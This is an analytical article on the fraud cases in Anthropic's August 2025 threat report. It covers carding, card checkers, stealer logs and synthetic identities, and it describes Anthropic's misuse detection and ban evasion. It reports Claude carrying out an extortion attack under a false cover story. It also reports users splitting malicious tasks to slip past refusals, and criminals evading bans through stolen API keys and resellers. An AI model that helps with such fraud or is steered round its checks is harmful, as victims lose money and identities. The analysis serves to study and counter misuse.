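# Claude in card fraud and synthetic identity fraud: the cases in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report

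## How card fraud and synthetic identity fraud work

On 27 August 2025, Anthropic published ten case studies of people who had misused its AI model Claude or tried to. The *Threat Intelligence Report*, by Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein, covers extortion, ransomware, hacking, North Korean job scams and fraud. The report groups four of the cases as fraud: a tool for sorting data stolen from infected computers, a shop that checked and resold stolen payment cards, a chatbot for romance scammers, and a service that supplied synthetic identities. Card fraud and synthetic identity fraud are both older than AI models like Claude, and it is hard to judge what Claude added to them without knowing how they already worked.

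### From stolen card to purchase

Carding is the buying, selling and use of stolen payment card details. Criminals collect these details through phishing messages, malware, skimming devices and hacks of online shops and payment processors, according to *How card fraud is powered by underground card checkers* (2025), an overview by Intel 471, a security company that monitors criminal markets. The details are valuable because an online purchase may require only a name, card number, expiry date and security code. The payments industry calls these purchases "card-not-present" because the merchant never sees the physical card.

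Thieves often hide malicious code in online shops to copy customers' details as they pay. Recorded Future, a security company, counted more than 10,500 such infections active in 2025 in its *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* and estimated that they had compromised at least 23 million transactions.

Many of the stolen details then go on sale in underground shops. Some shops have a single owner, but most are marketplaces where many vendors supply cards and pay the administrators a commission. Recorded Future counted over 142 million card records on sale in 2025, 19% fewer than the year before. A similar number circulated for free, up 26%, though many of those lacked the name and address that online fraud usually requires. Among the for-sale records stolen from online purchases, 82% included an email address or phone number, so a buyer could also target the cardholder.

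A buyer of stolen card numbers cannot tell from a listing whether a card still works. The owner may have reported the theft, the bank may have cancelled the card, or the account may be empty. This uncertainty lowers the price, because a buyer who expects half of a batch not to work effectively pays twice the asking price for each working card. Sellers who can show that their cards work can charge more, and Intel 471 reports that markets do price cards this way.

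A card checker is a service that tells criminals whether a stolen card still works. Both sellers and buyers use it. In the more reliable test, the checker requests the bank's authorisation for a very small amount. Approval confirms that the card is live, but the attempt can also set off a fraud alarm and lock the card. Another test only checks whether anyone has flagged the card. It does not risk locking the card, but it may pass one that is inactive or has no money behind it. Some checkers also report whether a card has 3D Secure, which requires the cardholder to confirm an online payment with a password or code. Checkers cannot get past that step, but they let buyers avoid cards that have it.

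Once a check shows that a stolen card works, the buyer can use it online, put its details on a counterfeit card for use in shops, or resell it for more than an unchecked card.

Banks and merchants look for signs that the person paying is not the cardholder. Their methods include location data, two-step verification and bot detection, according to Intel 471. They also watch for card testing and flag the merchants where criminals do it. Recorded Future identified more than 1,350 merchants that criminals had compromised or abused for card testing in 2025, including an online shopping platform for schools and the payment system of a US state court. Of these merchants, 94% had not appeared in earlier years, which suggests that testers move to new merchants before the old ones are flagged. In Recorded Future's assessment, blanket controls often fail at large merchants, probably because a rule strict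 enough to stop the tests would also stop many ordinary customers.

Telegram channels that offer card testing exposed more than 27 million card records in 2025. Some of these channels also generate card numbers, so the total is not a count of people whose cards were stolen.

A checker therefore has to keep changing to remain useful. Much of the work is ordinary software maintenance, such as replacing connections that have stopped working and keeping the volume of tests low enough to avoid attention. Criminals did this long before AI coding tools existed. US prosecutors say that Try2Check, a checker the authorities shut down in 2023, started in 2005.

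### Stealer logs

Besides card details, criminals sell stealer logs. Each log contains the passwords, browsing data and other details that malware has copied from one infected computer. A log usually has several parts, and Anthropic names two common ones. Judging by their titles, one holds information about the user and the other lists the web domains found on the machine.

The value of a log depends on whose computer it came from. One may contain the password to a bank account or a company network, while another holds little beyond logins for games. Someone who buys thousands of logs cannot read them all, so they first look for the few that mention a bank, an employer or a cryptocurrency exchange, and then decide which victims to pursue. A plain text search for a bank's name works well enough for the first step. Working out what sort of person a victim is from their browsing history takes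 more effort, and one user in Anthropic's report used Claude to do this.

Criminals can use a working password to take over the account it opens. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update* (2026), a large credit bureau's survey of fraud trends, put account takeover at 3.14% of the suspected digital fraud that its clients reported in 2025, up from 2.3% in 2024. Stealer logs are one source of those passwords, but the figure does not separate them from phishing or data breaches.

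### Synthetic identities

American lenders used several definitions of synthetic identity fraud for years, which made cases hard to count. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, convened 12 fraud experts to agree on one and released it for voluntary use in April 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* defines the offence as inventing a person or organisation out of a combination of personal details, and doing so to profit or benefit dishonestly.

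The personal details in a synthetic identity can be primary or supplemental. Primary elements, such as a name, date of birth or Social Security number, can together identify one person. Supplemental elements, such as a postal address, email account or phone number, make an identity more convincing but cannot establish one. According to the Federal Reserve's *How is a Synthetic Identity Created?*, the invented person may be wholly fictitious, a real person with a few details altered, or a mix of real and false details.

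Stealing from a lender is only one use of a synthetic identity. Some people use one to hide a bad credit record, or to get a job or flat they could not get under their own name, and intend to pay what they owe. Others use one to launder money.

In ordinary identity theft, the criminal poses as a real person, who eventually notices an unfamiliar debt and complains. With a synthetic identity, only the fraudster receives the bills. Part of the identity may still belong to a real person, typically the Social Security number, which US lenders use to tell borrowers apart. But that person is often a child or an elderly person who isn't borrowing and so has no reason to check a credit file.

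The Federal Reserve's *Allure of a Synthetic to a Fraudster* explains that credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing, assume the first applicant to use a Social Security number is its rightful owner. This helps a fraudster who applies first, because anyone who later applies with the same number, including its true owner, has to prove who they are. Even a rejected application creates a credit file for the invented person.

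The Federal Reserve's *Use Case* on payment default gives an example. A woman with a history of fraud obtains a child's Social Security number and attaches it to an invented adult, "Shanna Roberts", named after a friend and an actress. Over a year she opens seven credit card and store card accounts in that name, most with a limit of about $5,000. For the next four years she pays every bill on time, and the lenders raise most of the limits to around $35,000. Then, in two weeks, she runs up about $350,000 and stops paying. Fraud investigators call this last stage a "bust-out". The child learns of the debts 13 years later and needs another three years to clear his record.

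Until the final fortnight, Shanna Roberts is a better customer than most real ones, so software that looks for missed payments finds nothing. Lenders also have little recourse afterwards. *Synthetic Identity Fraud*, a guide from Equifax, another credit bureau, points out that there is nobody to contact about the money, and that lenders who mistake the fraud for ordinary non-payment waste more effort by sending it to debt collectors.

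The line between synthetic identity fraud and identity theft is less clear than the definition implies. In another of the Federal Reserve's examples, a man buys a luxury car on credit using other people's real names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, and changes only the contact details. The Federal Reserve counts this as synthetic identity fraud, but a bank could reasonably classify it as identity theft. Banks that classify such cases differently will report different totals for each type of fraud.

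TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* argues that AI has removed the research, patience and upkeep that a credible synthetic identity used to require. TransUnion sells fraud detection, and the claim is too strong for a case like that of Shanna Roberts. AI can produce a plausible biography or a forged document in minutes, but it cannot speed up four years of on-time payments. It could plausibly let one person maintain many such identities at once.

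### What the two frauds cost

Payment card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) in the Nilson Report, a trade publication that surveys more than 2,000 financial institutions and other payment businesses. The figure covers losses to card issuers, merchants and payment processors on credit, debit and prepaid cards, so it includes fraud with lost or counterfeit cards as well as carding. Losses fell 1.2% from 2023, to about 6.4 cents per $100 spent. The United States accounted for 26% of card spending and 42% of the losses.

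Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) gives more recent national figures for Britain, using data from the banking trade body UK Finance. Losses on UK-issued cards were £594.9 million in 2025, slightly higher than in 2024 but below the £620.6 million of 2019. Card-not-present fraud, which includes most carding, made up £423.5 million of the 2025 total, or 71%.

The best-documented figure for synthetic identities is exposure, meaning the credit they could draw on rather than money already lost. TransUnion put US lenders' exposure at $2.6 billion at the end of 2025, down from $3.1 billion a year earlier, and its later guide gives $2.4 billion for the end of June 2026. The 2025 figure covers car loans, bank credit cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. TransUnion suggests that the fall may reflect fraudsters moving to less prepared industries such as healthcare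 and education. It may also mean that lenders have got better at spotting invented applicants.

Estimates of actual losses vary widely. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* cites research by Mitek Systems and Datos Insights that puts US losses on unsecured credit at $2.94 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020. A Federal Reserve official announcing the bank's fraud guidance gave an estimate of $20 billion for 2020, and the Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* quotes industry estimates of $20 billion to $40 billion a year. Some of the gap arises because the Mitek and Datos figures cover only unsecured credit. Some must also come from different guesses about how much bad debt is fraud that lenders never recognise.

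None of these totals separates AI-assisted fraud from other fraud. The card figures for 2024 predate the report by a year, so they can serve as a baseline but cannot show how Claude or any other model affected card fraud.

### Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one of two pieces of the company's technology that recur in the fraud cases. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude Code writes, runs and edits the software. It works in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and can read an entire existing project before changing it. It can also do much of the work of installing code and finding faults, which a chatbot that only suggests code leaves to the user.

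The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. A developer writes a connector for a database or a folder of files, and any AI application that supports the standard can use it. The model can then go through a large collection of files without a person pasting each one into a chat.

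## What the report says about the four fraud cases

The four fraud cases and their introduction fill the last five pages of the 25-page report. Each case is a short account of a single incident by investigators at Anthropic, whose product the criminals misused. Each has a sentence or two about the user, a list of what they did with Claude, a paragraph on impact and a brief profile. The list is closest to direct observation, because Anthropic can examine what people ask Claude to do. The company can see much less of what happens elsewhere, such as whether a stolen card sold or a victim sent money, so the paragraphs on impact are mostly inference.

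### The carding store

A Spanish-speaking user ran an invite-only website that checked and resold stolen payment cards. The user maintained and improved the site with Claude Code, which suggests it already existed, though Anthropic does not say who first built it.

Much of the work concerned the site's connections to card checkers. The user had Claude Code write software that rotated between three checkers and switched automatically if one stopped working. Anthropic does not say why the site used several, but a store that relies on one checker cannot verify its cards when that checker goes down. Anthropic also mentions "dynamic API discovery" (an API is the interface through which one program uses another), which probably means that the software could find replacement connections by itself.

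Other features helped the store avoid detection. It throttled its card tests and processed stolen cards in batches with deliberate delays. Tests spread out over time are harder for banks and merchants to spot than a sudden burst. Anthropic also says the user set up "enterprise-grade operational security measures" but does not name any.

Anthropic titles the case "Carding store powered by AI", but by its description Claude Code worked on the software and the card checkers validated the cards. The title could give the impression that Claude tested the cards, and Help Net Security's news article on the report, *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns*, describes the store as relying on AI to validate them. Software of this kind can keep running after its owner loses access to Claude, although the owner would then have to find another way to maintain it.

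Anthropic says a system like this would typically require a team of skilled developers, but it offers no evidence, such as how long the work took or how well the store ran before. Failover and throttling are common in web software, and one experienced programmer can write both. Claude Code may well have saved the owner a lot of time, but without a comparison, nobody can estimate the uplift, meaning how much more the owner achieved with AI than without it. Anthropic says only that the new features could "potentially" make card fraud larger and more effective.

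### The stealer-log profiler

Another user connected Claude to stealer logs through MCP and built profiles of the people whose computers the logs came from. The system sorted the web domains in each log into categories such as "SOCIALINK", "DARK" and "GAME", and ranked each person's interests by how often they visited each domain. Anthropic says the user also looked for security weaknesses in people's browsing habits, but gives no example.

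Profiles like these could help a criminal pick the most valuable victims out of thousands of logs. A ranked list of interests could also suggest what kind of message a victim would believe. An ordinary script can count visits and match domains against a list, so Claude's main advantage was probably that it could classify sites nobody had listed beforehand.

Part of the evidence comes from the user, who demonstrated the system on XSS, a Russian-language crime forum. Anthropic reproduces an image of the demonstration. People who show off tools on such forums have a reason to make them look good. Anthropic says the system allowed more sophisticated targeting in later attacks, but describes no such attack.

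Police arrested the suspected administrator of XSS in Kyiv on 22 July 2025, shortly before the report came out, and seized the forum's public web domain, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. Krebs on Security (2025), also a security site, reported that the forum had more than 50,000 members and described panic among them after the arrest. Nothing connects the arrest to the profiler. French police had opened their investigation of the forum in 2021, before Claude existed, and Anthropic does not mention the arrest or say when the demonstration took place.

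Anthropic says that the user in this case worked with Claude "to refine evasion techniques and operational reliability", but the sentence looks misplaced, because a tool for sorting stolen data has nothing obvious to evade. The same sentence appears two pages earlier in the case of a Russian-speaking malware developer, where it makes sense. Anthropic probably copied it by mistake, so it is weak evidence of what the profiler's creator did.

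### The romance scam bot

Anthropic learned of the romance scam bot from an independent researcher, and its report links to the researcher's post, FrankonFraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT*. The bot is therefore the only one of the four fraud cases with substantial public evidence from outside the company.

The bot ran on Telegram and gave users access to several AI models. It advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning high emotional intelligence, and used other models to make images. It offered replies for different stages of a romance scam and supported several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Because the bot's messages and linked channels were mainly in Chinese, Anthropic suggests that Chinese groups may have been using it against foreign victims.

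Anthropic illustrates the case with a single exchange, in which a user uploads a picture of a man in a tie and asks how best to compliment him (Field, *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, The Verge, 2025). The researcher's slides, FrankonFraud's *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025), contain many more exchanges, because anyone in the Telegram channel could read the requests. One user wanted an English version of a Chinese message that told a man called Peter to rest more for his blood pressure and praised his daughter's looks. Others asked for a picture to show that they had been in hospital, or for scenery from Sydney. FrankonFraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* describes an elderly man who had told a scammer that his daughter wanted him to move to California so she could help him. The scammer used the bot to write a sympathetic answer about the man's "deep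 fatherly love".

Many of these requests would look harmless on their own. People translate affectionate messages every day, and it is hard for a model to identify a fraudster from the message alone.

The examples do not show which model wrote each reply, and the slides say only that the bot "claims to use" Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic, which is better placed to know, states as fact that the bot used Claude but does not explain how the operators got access.

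Estimates of the bot's audience differ because they measure different things. Anthropic reports more than 10,000 monthly users. In a company video about the report, transcribed in a dataset on Hugging Face, one of its investigators says "tens of thousands of users" without giving a period. FrankonFraud counted over 81,000 members in the Telegram channel, and the post about ChatGPT gives over 131,000, but many members of a channel may never use its bot. None of these figures measures how many people the bot helped to defraud.

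### The synthetic identity service

Anthropic's own description of the synthetic identity service is one sentence long. The company says it discovered someone who had "successfully launched an operational synthetic identity service" and had used Claude for "various components of their infrastructure". It does not specify whether that infrastructure included, for example, a website, a customer database or the software that invents the people. It also gives no information about the service's customers or what they bought.

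The rest of the page repeats the carding case word for word, including the three rotating card checkers, the delayed batches of stolen cards, the paragraph on impact and the profile of a person who "operated a carding service". The description of the case does not mention synthetic identities again.

This is almost certainly an editing mistake. One person could sell both stolen cards and invented identities, but Anthropic would then have had little reason to present two separate cases, and it doesn't connect them. The report's contents list also places all four fraud cases one page later than they appear, which suggests that the layout changed late.

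Anthropic does not appear to have issued a corrected edition. A copy of the report from 28 August 2025, the day after publication, contains the repeated text. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, links to the same file. The company's announcement of the August report also linked to it in a copy saved by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, in March 2026. The announcement still had no correction notice in November 2026.

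The Hacker News (2025) soon repeated the mistake. It combined the one original sentence with the text from the carding case and reported that the identity service "rotates between three card validation services". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, omits the four fraud cases from its own description of *Incident 1201*. But it also stores the full Hacker News article, so researchers who consult the database may encounter the error.

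*Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, a post by the research and advisory firm Forrester, lists creating synthetic identities among criminals' uses of Claude. That is plausible, but Anthropic says only that Claude helped with the service's infrastructure, which might not include inventing the identities. The report has better evidence of Claude inventing identities in its case on North Korean job scams, where workers used it to write false careers for themselves.

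### Claims that go beyond the cases

In the four fraud cases, Anthropic does not describe anyone using Claude to take card details from a cardholder or a shop, although it says in both the report's executive summary and its announcement that fraudsters use AI for "stealing credit card information". The carding store dealt in cards that were already stolen, and Anthropic does not say where they came from. The profiler sorted stolen records of people's browsing, with no mention of payment cards.

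The loose wording affected how others described the case. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale*, an article for corporate security staff, says that the Spanish-speaking user's website was "designed to steal people's credit card information". A reader would conclude that Claude had helped to build a phishing site or something similar. The difference between stealing card data and selling it matters for prevention, because better security at online shops might stop a theft but would not stop a store from selling data that has already been stolen.

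The summary also claims that AI lets people with few technical skills carry out complex crimes. This seems to conflict with the carding case, in which Anthropic credits the owner with "sophisticated technical capabilities". The investigators may have judged the owner's skill by the quality of the software, in which case they were partly judging Claude's work. But if the owner was a capable programmer, Claude Code mainly saved time. Help Net Security reads the fraud cases as showing that AI can hide a criminal's limited technical knowledge, but there is no evidence for or against this in the carding case.

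The romance scam bot fits the claim better. It helped users write persuasive messages in languages they may not have spoken well, without having to set up any software. However, the barrier it lowered was mostly language.

The announcement also lists "the use of multiple AI agents to commit fraud" among the full report's subjects. An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, as Claude Code does when it writes and tests a program. None of the fraud cases in the report describes several agents working together. The closest is the romance scam bot, which offered several models that answered requests, so the phrase may come from confusing models with agents.

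Anthropic's broadest claim is that criminals' use of AI is creating "an end-to-end fraud supply chain". In a supply chain, one business provides what the next one needs. The profiler might pass promising victims to a scammer, for example, or the identity service might buy personal details from the carding store. Anthropic reports no such dealings. It describes a user of a Russian-language forum, a Spanish-speaking store owner, a bot that operated mainly in Chinese and an unidentified seller of identities, and gives no evidence that the people behind them knew of one another.

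The fraud cases also leave out steps in the supposed chain. They do not cover the theft of the cards or the infections that produced the stealer logs, and they do not follow any card to a fraudulent purchase. They support a more modest claim, that separate criminals used Claude for several kinds of work that fraud depends on.

In the company video, an investigator goes further and says that "all scam infrastructure end-to-end is starting to use AI models". Forrester advises security chiefs that "Fraud is no longer manual". The report's four selected cases cannot establish either claim. Jacob Klein, who leads the investigators and co-wrote the report, says in the same video that sophisticated misuse of this kind is very rare on Anthropic's platform. AI could still be common in scams generally, since criminals can use other companies' models, but the report does not measure how common.

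### Missing details

Anthropic does not say how many cards the store checked or sold, and it does not count victims or estimate losses for any of the four fraud cases. The only measure of scale it gives is the bot's number of monthly users. It also does not say when the misuse began or ended, so the store's owner could have used Claude Code for days or for months.

Anthropic's report does not identify the version of Claude used in the fraud cases. Versions differ in how well they write software and in what they refuse to do, so readers cannot tell whether a newer model would have helped the same user more or less. The report also mentions no arrests in these cases.

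The fraud section also omits the users' prompts. For some other cases, Anthropic prints simulated prompts that show the kind of thing a user typed, but here it includes only images from the forum and the bot. Without the prompts, it is unclear whether the carding store's owner openly told Claude that the cards were stolen or passed the work off as ordinary payment software. If the owner was open about it, Claude failed to refuse a plainly criminal request, and if the owner disguised the work, it failed to detect the fraud. Anthropic does not say whether Claude refused any requests in the fraud cases.

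Some of these omissions may be deliberate, since exact prompts could help other criminals and details about a suspect could harm a police investigation. Those reasons apply less to dates and model names. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report gives both in general terms. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as the kinds of Claude model involved.

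## How Anthropic responded, and how the fraud cases compare with the others

Anthropic does not say how it responded to any of the four fraud cases. The fraud pages mention no ban, no new classifier (an automated tool that flags or blocks certain kinds of use) and no warning to banks. For the extortion, North Korean job fraud and ransomware cases, Anthropic lists what it did in a paragraph headed "Mitigation".

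Anthropic probably banned the fraudsters it could identify. The best evidence is its previous threat report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025), in which the company says it banned the accounts in every case it describes, including that of a user who collected posts from Telegram groups dealing in stealer logs. It also seems unlikely that Anthropic would investigate a carding store, publish the findings and leave the owner's account open.

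Any response beyond a ban is harder to infer. In its announcement of the August report, Anthropic says that the abuses it uncovered led to better safeguards and that it shared indicators, the technical traces by which others can recognise the same actor. But that statement covers only the three cases the announcement summarises, which include none of the four fraud cases. Even a ban is uncertain for the romance scam bot, because its operators may have reached Claude through somebody else's account.

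Sharing information about the carding store could have mattered more than banning its owner. The store's software connected to three card checkers, and details of those connections might have helped banks and card networks trace the card tests. Anthropic does not say whether it shared this information with them.

### The ten cases side by side

The table lists all ten cases as Anthropic describes them. "Not stated" means that Anthropic gives no information, so it may still have acted, and people may still have been harmed.

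| Case | Actor | What Claude did | How Anthropic found it | Stated response | Stated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | One criminal | Broke into networks, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom notes | Investigators' own search | Bans, new classifier and detection method, shared indicators | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
| Job fraud | North Korean IT workers | Invented careers, helped in interviews, did technical work | Public reports and shared intelligence | Bans, better matching of indicators, shared findings | Income for weapons programmes |
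| Ransomware sales | UK-based seller | Wrote the ransomware | Not stated | Ban, new malware detection, alert to partners | Kits on sale for $400 to $1,200; no named victims |
| Attacks on Vietnamese infrastructure | Chinese hacking group or individual | Wrote tools, analysed data, advised on attacks | Investigators' own search | Extra monitoring, new detection systems, shared intelligence | Apparent break-ins at telecoms companies and government databases |
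| Blocked malware campaign | North Korean hackers | Nothing | Automated checks | Bans on two of four accounts | None through Claude |
| Malware development | Russian-speaking developer | Wrote and disguised malware | Clio, an analysis tool | Not stated | Possible use against victims |
| Stealer-log profiler | User of a Russian-language crime forum | Sorted stolen browsing data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
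| Carding store | Spanish-speaking owner | Improved the store's software | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Romance scam bot | Operators working mainly in Chinese | Wrote messages for scammers | Outside researcher | Not stated | Over 10,000 monthly users; no count of victims |
| Synthetic identity service | Unidentified seller | Helped with unspecified infrastructure | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

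The report's format may partly explain why it states no response to the fraud cases. The three cases with a mitigation paragraph are three to seven pages long, while the other seven are about a page each. Anthropic also states no response to the Russian-speaking malware developer, and in the Vietnamese case it describes monitoring and intelligence sharing but no ban. The omissions are therefore not limited to fraud, although fraud is the only subject for which the report describes no measures in any of its cases.

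The evidence of harm is uneven outside the fraud cases too. The extortionist demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. Anthropic cites an FBI assessment that North Korean job fraud earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure covers the whole scheme, which began before AI models like Claude existed.

In the Russian-speaking developer's case, new malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing it. Anthropic takes uploads from Russia, Britain and Ukraine as a sign that the developer may have been using the malware on victims. Some of the uploads could have come from the developer, since malware authors use such services to test whether antivirus programs detect their malware.

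### Building a business and carrying out an attack

Claude Code helped build a criminal business's software in the carding case, but in the extortion case it carried out much of the attack. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords during break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It also studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their financial figures. The criminal gave Claude standing instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing, but Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions.

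Anthropic could count victims in the extortion case but not in the carding case, probably because different data passed through Claude in each. The extortionist's stolen files passed through Claude, so investigators could see which organisations they came from. The carding store sent its cards to outside checking services, and Claude could write the software for that without seeing any real card numbers.

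What Anthropic can prevent depends on how criminals use Claude. If Claude refuses to continue halfway through a break-in, the attacker has to find another way to finish it, whereas a carding store keeps selling cards without a feature that Claude refuses to add.

Two other fraud operations used Claude in their daily work, the profiler to process stolen logs and the romance scam bot to write messages. Anthropic does not describe Claude choosing victims or acting on its own in either case. The North Korean workers relied on Claude more heavily. About 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job, and Anthropic says they seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without help. It describes the ransomware seller as similarly dependent, but says the carding store's owner had sophisticated skills.

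Later data suggest that criminals more often use Claude to build tools than to operate inside a victim's network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used AI to develop malware or other attack capabilities. Only 6.5% had used it for "lateral movement" (spreading from one computer to others after a break-in).

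The study, which shares two authors with the August report, covers hacking rather than fraud and includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. It therefore cannot show how common carding stores are among Claude's users. It does suggest that the extortion case, which opens the August report, was unusual even among serious misuse.

### How Anthropic finds misuse

Anthropic described its methods in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published two weeks before the threat report. The first is a set of classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that each look for a particular kind of violation during a conversation. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to write malware, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude away from helping, and in a few kinds of cases it can stop the reply. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or the loss of the account.

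Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time can miss harm that is visible only across many. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site, or running a "click farm" that cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

Sumers and colleagues use an AI model to summarise each exchange, and then to summarise hundreds of those summaries, usually from a single user. The final report rates the possible harm and cites specific exchanges so that a human reviewer can check the model's interpretation. Staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm. They developed the method for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and Anthropic has since also used it to look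 for hacking. The method might reveal activity such as a carding store built over many sessions, but Anthropic does not say whether it did.

Clio looks for patterns across many users. A model first extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). The tool then groups similar conversations and discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts can browse the results without reading the conversations, and flag suspicious groups for investigation. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. It has since renamed the tool "Anthropic Insights". *CLIOPATRA*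 (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes how well the tool protects privacy.

Clio is better at detecting coordinated abuse than a single criminal with an unusual project, because the rule that protects individuals' privacy can also hide a lone offender. It still led Anthropic to the Russian-speaking malware developer, perhaps because that person's requests resembled those of enough other users to form a group, which investigators then examined more closely.

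Checking accounts against known indicators can stop misuse before a user types anything. In October 2024, North Korean hackers created four Claude accounts using internet addresses and domains that other companies had already linked to them. Automated checks banned two of the accounts at once, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. After the job fraud case, Anthropic improved its tools for storing such indicators and comparing them with activity on its platform. The method works only if someone has already identified the actor, so it would not catch a previously unknown carding store owner.

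Human investigators look for what the automated systems miss. They follow up unusual spikes in an account's activity, compare outside reports with the company's own records, and watch social media, messaging apps and hacker forums. Anthropic found both the extortionist and the attacker in Vietnam through what it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", which means searching without an alert from the standard system. Neither discovery was early, since the extortionist had potentially affected 17 organisations within a month and the Vietnamese campaign lasted nine months.

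Investigators may have found the stealer-log profiler by watching the forum where its creator demonstrated it, though Anthropic does not say so. Anthropic explains how it discovered only one of the fraud cases, the romance scam bot, which it found through an outside lead. An outsider would be less likely to come across the carding store because it was invite-only.

### Why card-checking code looks ordinary

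Legitimate businesses use versions of most of what Claude Code built for the carding store. A hotel or subscription service may request an authorisation for a tiny amount to confirm that a new customer's card works. Large online shops often connect to more than one payment processor and switch when one fails. They also limit how quickly they send requests and handle recurring payments in batches.

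A card checker is criminal mostly because of facts outside its code. The cards belong to other people, and the delays are meant to keep banks from noticing. A user asking for help with a failed connection need not mention either fact, so the request alone gives a classifier little evidence of fraud. Anthropic made a similar point in April 2025 about a user who was trying to break into security cameras, saying that some of the techniques had legitimate uses and that only the wider context showed what they were for.

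Anthropic's more recent *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in one case Claude refused most openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic could make its classifiers stricter, but blocking all code for testing cards would also block many honest developers.

Anthropic has a partial workaround for this problem in hacking. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models now block clearly prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, and a verification programme lets security professionals continue with work that attackers might also do. The programme is meant for people who defend computer systems, so it does not help distinguish a payment developer from a carder.

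### What a ban can do

Anthropic bans far more accounts than it did when the fraud report came out. It reported banning 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). Its latest figures, published in July, show 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed 398,000 times in those six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed.

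Criminal use of Claude may not have grown at the same rate as the number of bans. Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason, so they do not show how many bans were for fraud. The later figures may also cover more kinds of violation. In August 2025 the company described only bans for breaking its Usage Policy, but by January 2026 its description also included breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where people may use Claude.

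The number of accounts can also exceed the number of people using them. One fake-news operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train its own models. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

Anthropic now checks some people's identities to make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may have to show a passport or other government photo ID, and sometimes take a live selfie, through an outside company, Persona. The checks apply in "a few use cases", and signs of abuse, such as reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, can also trigger one. Anthropic bans accounts that fail.

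Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that the checks will deter some hackers and make users' activity easier to trace, but that some users will switch to models that don't require identification or run one on their own computers. Fraudsters may be better than most users at passing the checks because they work with false and stolen identities. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who automated ways to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces, and who tricked other people into completing checks and then used the results. The report does not describe the criminal getting past Claude's checks.

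Some criminals avoid opening an account by stealing an API key, a secret code that lets a program use Claude at its owner's expense. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign in 2026 entirely on stolen keys. Another criminal used a stolen key for about three weeks, partly to keep developing a carding shop. The activity appears under the owner's name, so banning the account would punish the victim. The owner can cancel the key once someone notices the theft, but a thief who has collected several can switch to another.

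Others buy access from resellers. Okta, which sells login and identity software, investigated one that offered cheap access to Claude and had 881 registered users. The reseller passed their requests through a pool of accounts that came with free credit from cloud computing companies. Customers did not need their own accounts with Anthropic, so an identity check would have identified the reseller at most. Closing one account in the pool would also have made little difference to customers. Anthropic banned another service in May 2026 for evading the company's regional restrictions, but its operator was back within days.

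A ban also doesn't affect software that a criminal has already finished. Anthropic acknowledges this in a 2026 case in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system ran on local computers with a different AI model, so banning the consultant stopped Claude's help with the design but left the system in place.

The carding store's software could also have kept running after a ban. A ban would have disrupted the profiler sooner if it was still sorting new logs through Claude, but its creator could have connected the files to another model, since MCP is an open standard. The romance scam bot would have lost Claude's replies immediately, though it already offered its users other models.

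## What later cases and outside evidence add

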